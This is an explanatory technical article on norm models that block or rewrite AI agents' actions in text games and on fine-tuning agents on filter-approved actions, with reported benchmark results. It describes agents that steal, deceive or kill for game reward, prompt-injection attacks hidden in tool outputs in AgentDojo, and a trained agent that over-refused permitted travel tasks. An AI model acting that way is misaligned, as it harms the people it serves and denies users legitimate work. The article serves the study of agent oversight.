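# Fine-tuning an agent on actions that a norm filter has approved or revised

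## Norm models and how they filter an agent's actions

An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions to reach a goal, such as winning a game or fixing software. An agent that learns only from success at its task can pick up behavior that people object to, because the task doesn't penalize that behavior. One remedy is to check each action with a second model that has learned how people judge behavior, and to block or rewrite actions that fail before they take effect. Developers can then fine-tune the agent (train it further) on the approved or rewritten actions, hoping it will behave well with less checking.

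In a text adventure game, an agent reads a description of a scene with a victim. It can help, walk past, steal from the victim or destroy evidence, and the game awards zero points for all of these. Suppose the agent ranks the theft highest. Before the command reaches the game, a separate model receives it as a short sentence beginning with "I" and scores how immoral it is. The score is above a cutoff, so the theft drops to the bottom of the agent's ranking and the agent does something else.

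The agent's policy is its learned rule for choosing an action in a given situation. The norm model is a separate model that has learned from human judgments of conduct to score actions or label them as acceptable or not. A norm model that blocks, re-ranks or rewrites proposed actions while the agent acts is a decision-time filter. The filter here changes what the agent does without changing its policy.

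### Learning norms from judgments and stories

Norm models differ a good deal in where their judgments come from. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes a standard example, Delphi, which learned from 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. Paid crowdworkers had made these judgments for earlier datasets, and Delphi's training set included them unchanged. A model of this kind reproduces the opinions of the people who labeled its data, so its judgments are no more authoritative than theirs.

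Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) built a much smaller model from *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so each sentence is already labeled by the character it describes. The researchers collected 1,387 sentences, trained a language model on half of them, and reached 90.8% accuracy on the other half. Twenty participants who labeled sentences from the strip scored 81.8%. *Learning Norms from Stories* suggests that such a model might bias an agent toward acceptable conduct in other settings, but does not test it on an agent.

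Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, were the first to use a story-trained norm model for policy shaping. In policy shaping, the agent learns by trial and error from the ordinary task reward, while a second source of information re-ranks its options at every step. The team built three small text worlds. In one, a superhero must stop a bank robbery. The quick route involves beating an informant and shooting robbers, while the slow route relies on asking and persuading. An agent that learned from task reward alone favored the quick route, whereas the shaped agent leaned toward the slow one, though not consistently.

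In a world set in a post office, the agent gave up a chance at reward each time it helped a customer or coworker. The shaped agent helped far more often than the others, but its task score was about 40% of the highest observed. Two variants that incorporated the norm model's output into the reward, instead of using it to re-rank actions, almost never helped anyone in the post office, although they had taken the peaceful route more reliably than the shaped agent in the superhero world.

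The norm model's accuracy on the comic strip it was trained on was evidently a poor guide to its accuracy on game commands. Crowdworkers had written three descriptions of every action, and under one set of phrasings the model gave some actions the opposite of their intended label, so the agent learned a mixture of both routes. Averaged over phrasings, the model rated "annoy teammates" as more acceptable than not (0.345 against 0.218) and "go north" as slightly unacceptable (0.274 against 0.310).

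### The Jiminy Cricket games

Later in 2021, *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) tested the same idea on a far larger scale, using 25 text adventures from the 1980s publisher Infocom. Over six months, a team of students read through more than 400,000 lines of source code and marked every morally significant event. Each harmful act has a severity from 1 to 3, with attempted theft rated 1, theft 2 and murder 3. The agent never sees these marks, which are used only to measure its conduct. Game rewards were a poor guide to moral conduct, since 17.2% of the actions that earned points in expert walkthroughs were immoral.

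The underlying agent, CALM, uses a small language model to propose commands and a second network to estimate how many points each will bring. The filter changes those estimates by the rule

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ]

Here c is the context, the text available to the agent, and a is a candidate command. Q(c, a) is the learned estimate of the game reward that will follow from giving that command in that context, and Q′(c, a) is the estimate after filtering. The norm model supplies f(a), a score for how immoral the command is, and τ (tau) is the cutoff. The expression 1[f(a) > τ] equals 1 when the score exceeds the cutoff and 0 otherwise. γ (gamma) is the size of the deduction, which Hendrycks and colleagues fixed at 10, large enough to effectively ban commands that exceed the cutoff. If theft had an estimated value of 4 and walking away a value of 3, the deduction would lower theft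 to −6, below walking away.

The rule re-ranks commands without deleting any. When the norm model flags every candidate, they all lose 10 and the agent's ranking stays the same. The score depends only on the command, since f takes a and not c. The norm model receives the word "I", the command and a full stop, with no information about whose property is involved or what has just happened.

Each method ran on all 25 games from five starting points, spaced from the opening to 80% of the way through an expert's walkthrough. Agents that start only at the opening tend to get stuck near it, and the later starts let the unfiltered agent encounter 240% more distinct morally marked events. Immorality in the table is the total severity of the agent's harmful acts toward others in an episode of at most 100 actions. Completion is the percentage of the remaining points that the agent collected.

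| Method | Immorality | Completion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Norm model as filter | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| Norm model as reward penalty | 2.15 | 3.68 |
| Perfect oracle as filter | 0.13 | 3.52 |
| Perfect oracle as reward penalty | 1.26 | 3.64 |

The filter cut immorality by 39% on average and lowered it in 22 of the 25 games. Hendrycks and colleagues write 64% in their text, which is roughly how much higher the unfiltered average is than the filtered one. Completion barely changed, which is encouraging, but the agents were weak players who collected under 4% of the available points, so the finding covers little of what the games demand. The human experts' walkthroughs, which finish the games, have an immorality score of 14.12. A stronger player would presumably meet more situations in which scoring points conflicts with good conduct.

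When the researchers replaced the hard cutoff with a penalty proportional to the norm model's raw score, immorality rose to 2.42 and completion fell to 3.08, because small errors in the score then affected every choice.

Unlike the filter, the reward penalty leaves the agent free to repeat a flagged action, but deducts 0.5 points of reward each time. The agent's own Q estimates incorporate what it learns from the penalty, so it needs no norm model when choosing an action. The result of 2.15 is therefore an early sign that part of a filter's effect can move into the policy. The later GALAD agent developed this approach further by weighting its training with a norm model's scores. The filtered agent's result of 1.90 does not show how that agent would behave without its filter, which ran throughout training and while the researchers measured its conduct.

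The oracle rows replace the norm model with the games' own moral annotations. With these perfect judgments, immorality falls to 0.13, and the rest comes from situations the underlying agent could not avoid. The norm model's mistakes therefore account for most of the gap between 1.90 and 0.13. The model is a RoBERTa network trained on a public set of commonsense moral judgments. It scored only 63.4% on a hard test set of such questions, where guessing would get about half right.

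Norm models have improved since then. In *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese test of moral understanding, GPT-4o answered 94.3% of the commonsense questions correctly. The two percentages do not measure progress exactly because the test sets differ, and GPT-4o scored only 44.5% on the virtue-ethics questions, which had a stricter scoring rule. Still, making everyday moral judgments about short descriptions is no longer the obstacle it was in 2021.

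Better judgment about norms has not by itself made agents behave better. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) placed GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro in 550 simulated everyday scenes where they could reach a goal politely or rudely, such as by waiting in a queue or cutting through it. The instructions did not mention the norm. The models reached the goal 67.4% of the time and followed the norm 24.7% of the time. Compliance rose when the researchers named the general category of norm, and rose again when they stated the rule, so the models could often comply once prompted. Written cues from a trained norm model that looked at the scene also helped, more than a list of general norms retrieved from a database did. The agent receives this cue before it proposes an action, whereas the Jiminy Cricket filter acts afterward, but both methods depend on a second model at the moment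 of decision.

### Filters on the MACHIAVELLI games

Recent work on decision-time filters mostly uses MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenarios. The player picks from a short list of options, and annotations record whether an option involves deception, killing, stealing and so on.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, took agents that had learned purely to collect points and added a filter only at test time. They trained a separate classifier for each kind of wrongdoing and then blended its preferences with the agent's:

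π(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_classifier(a)

The blended policy π gives the final probability of choosing option a. P_agent is the probability under the original policy, and P_classifier is higher for options that look free of the wrongdoing in question. At α = 0 the agent follows its original policy, and at α = 1 only the classifier's probabilities determine the choice.

On ten games, the unfiltered agent's violations came to 162, on a scale where a random player's are 100. Blending at α = 0.5 cut violations to 100, but also cut the agent's points from 29.7 to 15.6. At α = 1, violations fell to 95 and points to 11.9, about what a random player earns. These totals are averages over agents that each steered away from one kind of wrongdoing. A classifier could reduce the kind it targeted much more. With full control, the one for killing cut killings from 162 to 50. Steering away from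 killing or physical harm tended to come with more deception and spying, probably because the alternative in these games is often a milder wrong.

Some of the lost points may come from false alarms. The classifiers averaged 88.8% accuracy, but only about 100 examples involved killing, compared with nearly 20,000 that did not. At that accuracy, a classifier for killing would wrongly flag some 2,000 options and correctly flag about 90.

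The more informative comparison is with an agent whose estimates were lowered by a norm model during training, as in the Jiminy Cricket rule, except that this norm model considered the scenario as well as the action. The agent scored 106 on violations and kept 27.7 points. Its conduct was nearly the same as that of the α = 0.5 agent, but it lost only 2 points, compared with 14 for the test-time filter. This is probably because an agent corrected during training can learn other ways to score, whereas a filter added later interrupts plans the agent formed without it.

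Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, kept the filter at decision time and made its strength adjustable. Their main agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rates each option for its value in the game. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate the same options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The system adds up the differences between these ratings and those of a cautious fallback option, multiplies the sum by a weight λ (lambda), and subtracts the result from the option's value. After each step, λ rises if the chosen option broke a norm by more than the target rate allows, and falls otherwise. The deduction therefore changes with experience, unlike the fixed deduction of 10 in the Jiminy Cricket rule. Overman and Bayati prove that the average violation rate settles at or below the target, whatever situations arise, provided that a safe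 fallback always exists and the system observes each violation.

In the game *Pendragon Rising*, with a target of 10%, avoidable violations fell from 30.0% to 8.2% and the agent kept 76% of its reward. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, with the same target, they fell from 21.5% to 10.9% and reward fell from 54 to 49. Avoidable violations are those beyond the minimum that the available options allowed.

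Overman and Bayati's method keeps the most reward of any decision-time method tested on the benchmark so far, though it can be compared only loosely with that of Mujtaba and colleagues because the games, agents and measures all differ, and Overman and Bayati tested two games. Their method also needs a violation label after every step, an advantage that real deployments seldom offer, and uses the same labels to pick the cautious fallback. In this experiment, the labels came from further calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that in many realistic settings such labels arrive rarely or come from a fallible judge.

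### Why move the filter's effect into the policy

The first reason to fine-tune the filter's effect into the policy, rather than keep running a filter that works this well, is the overhead it adds at every step. Most published measurements of this overhead are for guards against attacks and unsafe tool use, but the same calculation applies to norm filters because both call a second model to inspect the agent's actions.

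In *AgentBouncer* (2026), a language model judges an agent's critical operations during software tasks, about eight times per task. These checks add 38% to the cost and 79% to the running time. The guard in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) takes 1.57 seconds to review a step that takes the agent 3.75 seconds. Sending a plan back for revision takes even longer. With the guard in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the average step goes from 1.88 seconds to 6.98, and the worst case adds 24 seconds. A filter that rewrites actions is closer to this design than to one that only blocks them.

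*SARC* (2026), a proposal for building rules into agent systems, argues that designers should distill any check that needs another call to a language model into a fixed classifier or rule, because such a check roughly doubles the time per step and is as unpredictable as the agent it is supposed to restrain. Distillation means training one system to produce by itself what a larger or compound system produces. *SARC* applies it to the filter, which then needs less computation and stays in place. Distillation can also be applied to the agent, by training the policy alone to produce what the policy and filter produce together.

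Delay is the weaker half of the argument, because engineers have other ways to reduce it. The guard in *StepGuard* (2026) needs about 600 milliseconds and 196 generated tokens (word fragments) per call, which comes to 7% of total task time. In the tests of *SAFETY SENTRY*, a small classifier that returns only a verdict took 0.15 seconds per step. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) settles almost all actions with quick checks that need no language model and calls its model judge on only 3.1% of them, which cuts the added delay from 2.4 seconds per run to 0.073. It is less clear whether norm judgments can be sped up this way, because *Agent-Sentry*'s quick checks trace where an action's inputs came from, and a rude or dishonest act may have ordinary inputs.

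Dependence on the filter is harder to remove. The agents in the experiment by Mujtaba and colleagues never changed, so their violations stood at 100 with the classifiers blended in at half weight but at 162 when the same policy ran without them. When the researchers reversed the classifiers to favor wrongdoing, even the agents that had trained under a norm model moved back toward their old rates of deception and killing. In *Pendragon Rising*, setting λ to zero brings back the 30% violation rate. A filter can be missing for ordinary reasons, such as an outage, a tight budget, a configuration error, or a copy of the policy that somebody runs on other hardware. In all of these cases, good conduct that depends on the filter disappears. Fine-tuning aims to leave some of that conduct in the policy, whether or not the filter also stays on.

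## Training only on the actions the filter approves

The simplest way to train a filter's effect into the policy is to let the agent propose actions, discard the ones the filter rejects, and train the agent to imitate the rest. This is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and each round has four steps.

1. The current policy proposes several actions in each of many situations.
2. The filter judges every proposal.
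3. The developers keep the approved proposals, each paired with the situation it came from.
4. They adjust the policy so that the kept actions become as probable as possible. This is maximum-likelihood training, which is also how developers fine-tune models on examples written by people.

The new policy can then propose actions for another round. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes a typical round for an agent that handles multi-turn requests with software tools. The agent attempted each of 157 scenarios ten times, and a language model judge passed 1,078 of the 1,570 runs. The developers split the passing runs into 5,017 training examples, each pairing the history up to some point with the agent's next response.

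The loop goes back to expert iteration, which *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) applied to the board game Hex. A neural network quickly suggests moves, a slower search looks ahead to find better ones, and the network learns to imitate the search. The search then uses the improved network to look ahead more effectively, and the cycle repeats. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler version called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Models wrote 100 solutions to each school math problem in a training set, and a program removed wrong answers and near-duplicates. Training on the remaining solutions raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. A 33-billion-parameter model gained nothing, because it already solved the training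 problems 89% of the time and its correct solutions hardly varied.

Developers now use the method mostly as an early training stage for agents that work for hours. In *Marathoner* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a strong model called Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 programming tasks through three agent programs. The team kept the 40,820 runs that passed every test, trained a much smaller model on them, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from reward). The filter here is a set of software tests, which check whether the code works but not whether the agent behaved acceptably along the way.

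### The policy that training aims at

Suppose the filter gives a fixed yes or no to each action a in each situation s, and let π(a|s) be the probability that the old policy chooses a in s. Sampling from the old policy and discarding the rejected actions produces samples from a new policy:

π′(a|s) = π(a|s) · 1[approved] / Z(s)

The term 1[approved] is 1 if the filter approves the action and 0 otherwise. Z(s) is the approval rate, the total probability that the old policy gives to approved actions in situation s. Dividing by Z(s) makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

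Training multiplies the probability of every approved action by the same factor, 1/Z, where Z is the total probability the agent gave to approved actions before training. If the agent was twice as likely to walk past a victim as to help, and the filter approves both actions, the agent is still twice as likely to walk past after training. The method removes the actions the filter rejects but adds no preference for the better of two approved actions.

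Training leads the policy πθ to π′ because the training loss is lowest when the two are equal. The loss is the average of −ln πθ(a|s) over the kept actions, which equals a constant plus the KL divergence KL(π′‖πθ). KL(p‖q) measures how far apart two policies are. It is the average of ln(p/q) over actions drawn from p, in nats, and it is zero only when p and q match.

The distance from the old policy follows in one line. For every action that π′ can choose, the ratio π′/π is 1/Z, so the average of its logarithm is

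KL(π′‖π) = ln(1/Z) = −ln Z

Of all policies that take only approved actions, the target policy π′ is the closest to the original policy π. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) prove this in *ThinkSafe* by showing that any such policy r satisfies KL(r‖π) = −ln Z + KL(r‖π′), where the last term is zero only if r is π′. They also show that the average of any score between 0 and 1, such as the rate of correct answers, differs between π and π′ by at most 1 − Z. A filter that rejects few actions can therefore do little damage to the agent's other abilities, at least in the target policy. Picking the approved action with the highest task reward would move the policy further from π than −ln Z.

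When another model supplies the samples, as Kimi K3 did for *Marathoner*, the target is that model's policy, filtered and rescaled in the same way (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2025, *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning*). The agent then learns the other model's tendencies as well as which actions the filter approves, and −ln Z no longer measures how far the agent has moved.

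### A worked example

Suppose 20% of an agent's proposed actions break a norm. The filter blocks 80% of those and 5% of the acceptable ones.

| Kind of action | Share of proposals | Proposed and passed | Share of kept actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 80% | 76% | 95% |
| Norm-breaking | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| All | 100% | 80% | 100% |

The approval rate Z is 0.80. Violations fall from 20% to 4/80, or 5%, and the policy moves by −ln 0.80, or 0.22 nats.

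A second round with the same verdicts does not change the policy. The new policy proposes only actions that the filter has already passed, so Z is 1 and the target equals the current policy. The remaining 5% are all false accepts (norm-breaking actions that the filter passes), so further rounds cannot remove them. Expert iteration can keep improving because its search gets stronger as the network does, whereas a norm model stays the same unless someone retrains it.

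The result changes if the filter's errors are random and independent each time it judges an action. In the second round, the filter would pass one fifth of the remaining violations (1% of all proposals) and 95% of the acceptable actions (90.25% of all proposals), so violations would make up 1/91.25, or 1.1%, of the kept actions. Each round multiplies the odds of a violation by 0.20/0.95, about 0.21, so a third round would reduce violations to 0.2% of the kept actions. With random errors, the first round also changes the policy less, by 0.09 nats instead of 0.22, because no action disappears completely.

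Real filters fall between these cases. A norm model always gives the same sentence the same score, but rewording the sentence can reverse the result, as it did for some of the game commands that Al Nahian and colleagues tested. Using new wordings in each round would make some of the model's errors behave like random ones, but an error caused by a gap in its training data would probably recur under most wordings.

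*Never Stop Thinking* (2026) illustrates what a fixed filter can miss. Its method trains a language agent in repeated rounds, with four attempts per scenario and the same automatic checks each time. One check rejects runs in which the agent speaks its private reasoning aloud. It discarded 34% of the agent's fresh runs, while a broader detector flagged 61%. Unless the broader detector raises many false alarms, further rounds with the narrower check would leave much of the habit in place.

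### How far real training falls short

The example also assumes that the filter is equally accurate in every situation, and that the trained agent meets the same mix of situations as before. Its most important assumption is that training reproduces π′ exactly.

Lee and colleagues give a bound for the case in which the trained policy πθ does not match π′ exactly. If the remaining distance KL(π′‖πθ) after training is δ, the filter will reject at most a fraction 1 − e^(−δ) of the trained policy's actions. For δ = 0.05 nats, this is 4.9%. In the worked example, the old policy starts at δ = 0.22, where the bound is 20%, exactly its actual rejection rate. The guarantee applies to the situations over which δ is small, and a close fit on the training data does not ensure a close fit elsewhere.

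The loss also penalizes leftover bad behavior fairly lightly. If a policy still gives 10% of its probability to rejected actions but otherwise matches the target, δ is only 0.11 nats. By contrast, if a policy gives almost no probability to a common approved action, δ is very large. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) describe this as a tradeoff in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. This kind of training preserves the variety of the original model's good answers better than reinforcement learning does, but it tends to leave some probability on bad ones.

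Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, measured the shortfall using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as the agent. It did banking, travel and office tasks in AgentDojo, a test environment where attackers hide instructions in the text that the agent's tools return. The filter was a fixed program derived from written security rules, which forbid, for example, certain money transfers to recipients the account holder never named. Before training, 37.2% of the agent's runs on held-out tasks contained a forbidden call. After Yu trained the agent on its own runs that had completed the task and passed the filter, the figure fell to 28.8% with the filter switched off.

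Yu counted violations with the same program that selected the training data, so a policy that matched the target everywhere would have scored zero. The small training set of 158 runs and the agent's unfamiliarity with the test tasks probably explain much of the gap from zero. The filter itself contributed little. Training on all successful runs, whether or not they passed the filter, brought violations down to 30.8%, and the difference of two points is no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Most successful runs were already free of violations, so the filter had little to remove.

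Fine-tuning can also change a policy in ways the formula does not predict. If every sample passes, Z is 1 and the target is the old policy, so training a model on its own unfiltered output should ideally change nothing. In an experiment that *daVinci-Agency* (2026) describes as self-distillation, such training cut an agent's average score on five benchmarks from 0.405 to 0.205. With filtering, the score rose slightly, from 0.405 to 0.421, so the filter mainly prevented damage in that experiment.

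### Rejected actions and situations where nothing passes

Training only on approved actions makes no use of the rejected ones. If an agent proposes three thefts and one honest purchase, the training set contains only the purchase. Theft becomes less likely only because the purchase becomes more likely and the probabilities must add up to 1. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that training on filtered samples maximizes a lower bound on the expected reward in reinforcement learning, where an acceptable output gets a reward of 1 and any other output gets 0 rather than a penalty.

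Yu's experiment suggests that the discarded runs hold most of the useful information. After the imitation stage, Yu continued training on pairs of runs at the same task, raising the probability of the approved run relative to the rejected one. Each rejected run stopped right after the forbidden call. The violation rate fell from 28.8% to 10.3%. It was 31.9% when the rejected runs were failures that contained no violation, so the gain came from showing the agent what the filter forbids, not simply from training on pairs.

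The gain came with a loss in one training run, where the agent's success on travel tasks that required it to change something, rather than look something up, fell from 64.3% to zero. The agent presumably learned to avoid certain calls even where the rules allowed them. Imitation is less likely to cause this overreaction, since the agent sees only actions that passed the filter.

Filtering also tends to remove situations with a low approval rate from the training set. If the policy proposes an acceptable action 5% of the time, four attempts have only a 19% chance of producing at least one, and if all four fail, the situation drops out. The formula for π′ is undefined where Z is zero. The data therefore comes mainly from situations that the agent already handles well.

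Lee and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a strict filter. They sampled five replies to each prompt and kept the prompt only if a safety classifier passed all five. Under this rule, a prompt that the model answers safely 95% of the time has a 77% chance of staying in the data, compared with 3% for one that it answers safely half the time. After training on the remaining data, Qwen3-8B's average rate of harmful replies and unnecessary refusals rose from 19.6% to 21.3%. When the researchers instead told the model during sampling which prompts were harmful and that it should refuse them, training on the filtered replies lowered the average to 4.5%. The experiment involved single replies to chat prompts, but the selection effect is not specific to chat.

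Sampling more actions partly solves this problem. *EvoCUA* (2026), which trains an agent to operate a computer, adjusts the number of attempts at each task according to how often the agent succeeds. If the filter approves 5% of the agent's actions, 100 attempts will produce at least one acceptable action 99% of the time. But if the policy never proposes an acceptable action, the developers need another source of examples, such as a model that rewrites the rejected actions.

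### Whole runs and single steps

An agent takes many actions in sequence, so developers must decide whether to accept or reject whole runs or individual steps. Rejecting every run that contains a blocked step can discard most of the data. If each step independently passes with probability 0.80, 11% of ten-step runs and 1.2% of twenty-step runs pass completely. Even an agent that never broke a norm would lose 64% of its twenty-step runs to a filter that wrongly blocks 5% of acceptable actions.

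Selecting whole runs does have an advantage. The target policy at each step becomes

π′(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · 1[approved] · V(s, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and V(s, a) is the probability that every later step will also pass if the agent takes action a now. The extra factor favors actions that keep the agent out of situations where its later conduct tends to be bad. A filter that selects single steps can teach the agent to refuse a theft, but it cannot teach the agent to stay away from places where it usually ends up stealing.

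*WEFT* (Mao, He et al., 2026) reduces the waste by saving the state of the environment each time part of a task passes its check. When a part fails, the method restores the saved state and retries only that part, up to a set number of times. At an approval rate of 0.80, a twenty-step run would take 25 single-step attempts on average, where the whole-run method would need about 87 fresh starts. This saving requires an environment that developers can rewind, usually a simulated one. The method also gives up the factor V, because a step that leads to trouble stays in the data as long as some retry gets the agent out.

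Another approach keeps the failed runs and excludes only their bad steps from training. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) tested this on agents that repair software. They drew 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs from a public collection of about 25,000 runs by other models, 61% of which had failed. Claude 4 Sonnet, which was not shown whether a run had succeeded, labeled each step of the failed runs as good, unnecessary or harmful. Labeling 5,000 runs cost $660.

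The harmful steps stay in the text that the student model reads but have zero weight in the training loss. The student is therefore trained on the step that follows a mistake without being trained to make the mistake itself. If the original agent noticed its error and repaired it, the student learns the repair, whereas ordinary rejection sampling would have discarded the whole run.

Slinko and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on different versions of the data and tested each resulting model seven times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

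| Training data | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.0 |
| Successful and failed runs, all steps | 28.5 |
| Successful runs only | 30.9 |
| Successful runs, plus failed runs without harmful steps | 32.2 |
| Both kinds of run without harmful steps | 29.4 |

Adding the failed runs to the training data hurt the student's performance unless the harmful steps were masked. With masking, the student gained a modest 1.3 points over ordinary rejection sampling (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). Most of what the student learned did not depend on the filter, since training on the failed runs alone, with every step included, still brought it to about 28%.

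On 444 steps that the researchers labeled by hand, the critic found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it flagged as harmful were not. This inaccuracy probably explains the last row of the table. Successful runs have already passed the tests, so removing the steps that an unreliable critic flags loses more good examples than bad ones. Even a weak critic improves the data from failed runs, which have not passed the tests.

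How well this carries over to norms is uncertain. In these experiments, a harmful step is one that hinders the repair, and the sensible response to a coding mistake is to fix it. After a theft, however, the agent's next step may be to spend the money. A norm model that sees each command in isolation, like the one in the Jiminy Cricket games, would have no basis for rejecting that step, so the student would learn to spend stolen money even though the theft itself had been filtered out. To prevent this, the filter would need to see the earlier steps, or the developers would need to cut the run off at the violation.

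Slinko and colleagues gave every step a weight of either 0 or 1. Their loss also works with values in between, and they suggest that graded weights could improve the results further.

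## Weighting examples by the norm model's score: the GALAD agent

Rejection sampling gives the same weight to an action that barely passes the filter as to one that passes easily. Developers can instead keep every example and use the norm model's score to set how much the policy learns from each one. Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) built such an agent, GALAD (Game-value Alignment through Action Distillation), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* and tested it on the 25 Jiminy Cricket games. GALAD is an early and unusually direct example of distilling a norm model into an agent.

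### From Delphi's scores to a list of commands

The norm model is an 11-billion-parameter version of Delphi. It takes a command and the last two passages of game text as input, and outputs the probabilities that the action is good, neutral or bad. Ammanabrolu and colleagues call it a value prior because it supplies general knowledge of norms before the agent learns anything about its task.

GALAD plays without Delphi. A game like *Zork I* allows around 10¹⁴ possible commands at each step, so GALAD, like the CALM agent in the earlier experiments, uses a small language model to propose a short list. This action generator is a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, about a hundredth of Delphi's size. It was trained on about 687,000 pairs of a context and a command, drawn from transcripts of people playing more than 500 text games and from records of 31 games explored by oracle agents, which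 are programs that can play a game perfectly. The team excluded the Jiminy Cricket games from this data.

Delphi scores every pair, and the score scales the generator's training loss:

L_AD = λ · (1 − P(bad | c, a)) · L

L is the ordinary imitation loss on command a in context c, and P(bad | c, a) is Delphi's probability that the command is bad in that context. The constant λ is 10 for every example, so it doesn't change their relative weights. A command with P(bad | c, a) = 1 has a weight of zero, so the generator learns nothing from it.

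The generator then stays fixed while a second network, the Q-learner, learns from game reward alone to estimate the value of each command, as in CALM. At each step the generator produces 40 candidates, and the agent picks one at random, with higher estimates making a command more likely to be picked.

Weighting the training examples takes much less computation than filtering actions at decision time. The agent trains for 15,000 steps in each of eight parallel copies of a game, from each of 125 starting points. A decision-time filter would have to score up to 600 million candidate actions in one pass through all the starting points, whereas the weighting needs one score for each training pair.

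Unlike rejection-sampling fine-tuning, GALAD trains on other players' actions rather than the agent's own. The generator can therefore learn acceptable commands that an untrained agent would never propose. But Delphi never scores the agent's own mistakes, so bad habits peculiar to the agent go uncorrected.

GALAD also applies the norms before task training begins, whereas rejection sampling usually starts from an agent that can already do the task. The generator stays fixed during task training, so game reward can't undo what it has learned. But the Q-learner isn't trained to prefer a decent command to a harmful one when the generator lists both.

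### What soft weighting does to the probabilities

Let p(a|c) be how often the recorded players chose command a in context c. The weighted loss is lowest when the generator's probabilities are

q(a|c) = p(a|c) · (1 − P(bad | c, a)) / Z(c)

where Z(c) makes them add up to 1. Rejection sampling is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1.

Suppose players in some scene asked for a lantern as often as they stole it, and Delphi gives asking a P(bad) of 0.05 and stealing a P(bad) of 0.90. The commands' weights are then 0.95 and 0.10. After training, the generator proposes asking about 90% of the time (0.95/1.05) and stealing about 10%.

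Theft is now much rarer in the generator's output, but the generator writes a list of 40 candidate actions each time. If these were independent draws, theft would still appear at least once on 98% of the lists. The Q-learner then compares the candidates by expected points, and the agent will usually steal if stealing would earn the most.

Soft weighting works better against harmful commands that were already uncommon. If players chose a theft only 5% of the time, and everything else they did had a P(bad) of 0.05, weighting would lower the theft's share from 5% to 0.6%, and its chance of appearing among 40 draws from 87% to 20%. The real effect is probably stronger, because the generator's sampling method excludes the least likely words.

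Soft weights do have advantages over a cutoff. A small error in the score changes the weight only a little, whereas with a cutoff it could turn a pass into a block. Soft weights also keep scenes in which every option looks bad. If all the commands have a P(bad) of 0.90, their weights are equal and their relative probabilities don't change, although the scene counts for less in training overall.

The weight, 1 − P(bad), is the probability that an action is either good or neutral, so it doesn't distinguish between the two. Like rejection sampling, GALAD therefore teaches the generator to avoid harmful actions but not to prefer good actions over neutral ones.

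GALAD applies its soft weights only once. Training the generator again on its own weighted output would compound their effect, whereas a second round with a filter that gives fixed yes-or-no verdicts changes nothing. With soft weights, the second round would multiply the odds of theft by 0.10/0.95 again, cutting its share from about 10% to 1%. Small differences would also grow. After ten rounds, a command with a P(bad) of 0.05 would be three times as common as one at 0.15 that started out equally common, even if the difference between their scores was only noise in the norm model.

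### Results on the 25 games

The experiment used the same five starting points per game as Hendrycks and colleagues, and five training runs for each agent. The harm score below includes harm to the agent itself as well as to others. It ignores severity because reviewers of the games' labels agreed much less with the severity ratings than with the basic judgment of good or bad. The score is therefore not comparable with the immorality scores reported earlier.

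| Agent | Harm | Completion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No norm model (CALM) | 2.35 | 3.48 |
| RoBERTa filter | 1.48 | 3.39 |
| RoBERTa filter, generator trained on GALAD's data | 2.16 | 3.62 |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76 |
| GALAD with reversed weights | 2.20 | 3.49 |
| GALAD plus a filter | 1.33 | 3.54 |
| GALAD plus a reward penalty | 1.53 | 2.45 |
| GALAD plus a perfect oracle filter | 0.45 | 3.52 |

Ammanabrolu and colleagues summarize the result as 4% better task performance and 25% less harmful behavior than the best earlier approaches, but the two figures use different baselines. The 4% compares GALAD with the filtered agent that had GALAD's data; completion rose from 3.62 to 3.76. The 25% compares GALAD with the original filtered agent on harm divided by completion, which fell from 0.44 to 0.33. The harm score itself fell by 15%, from 1.48 to 1.26.

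GALAD's average improvement over the original filtered agent comes from a few games. GALAD did less harm in twelve games, more in twelve and the same amount in one. Harm fell from 3.28 to 0.93 in *Suspended*, from 3.49 to 1.80 in *Deadline* and from 2.45 to 1.02 in *Zork I*. In the other 22 games, the two agents have the same average harm, 1.26. In *The Lurking Horror*, GALAD did nearly twice as much harm as the filtered agent. For completion, the gains in *Moonmist* and *Starcross* together exceed the net gain across all the games.

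Matching the filtered agent is still a good result, because GALAD played without a norm model, in games its generator had not been trained on.

### Which comparisons isolate the distillation

Comparing the scores of GALAD and the original filtered agent does not isolate the effect of distillation, because GALAD also has more training data, and its norm model is far larger and reads the context as well as the command.

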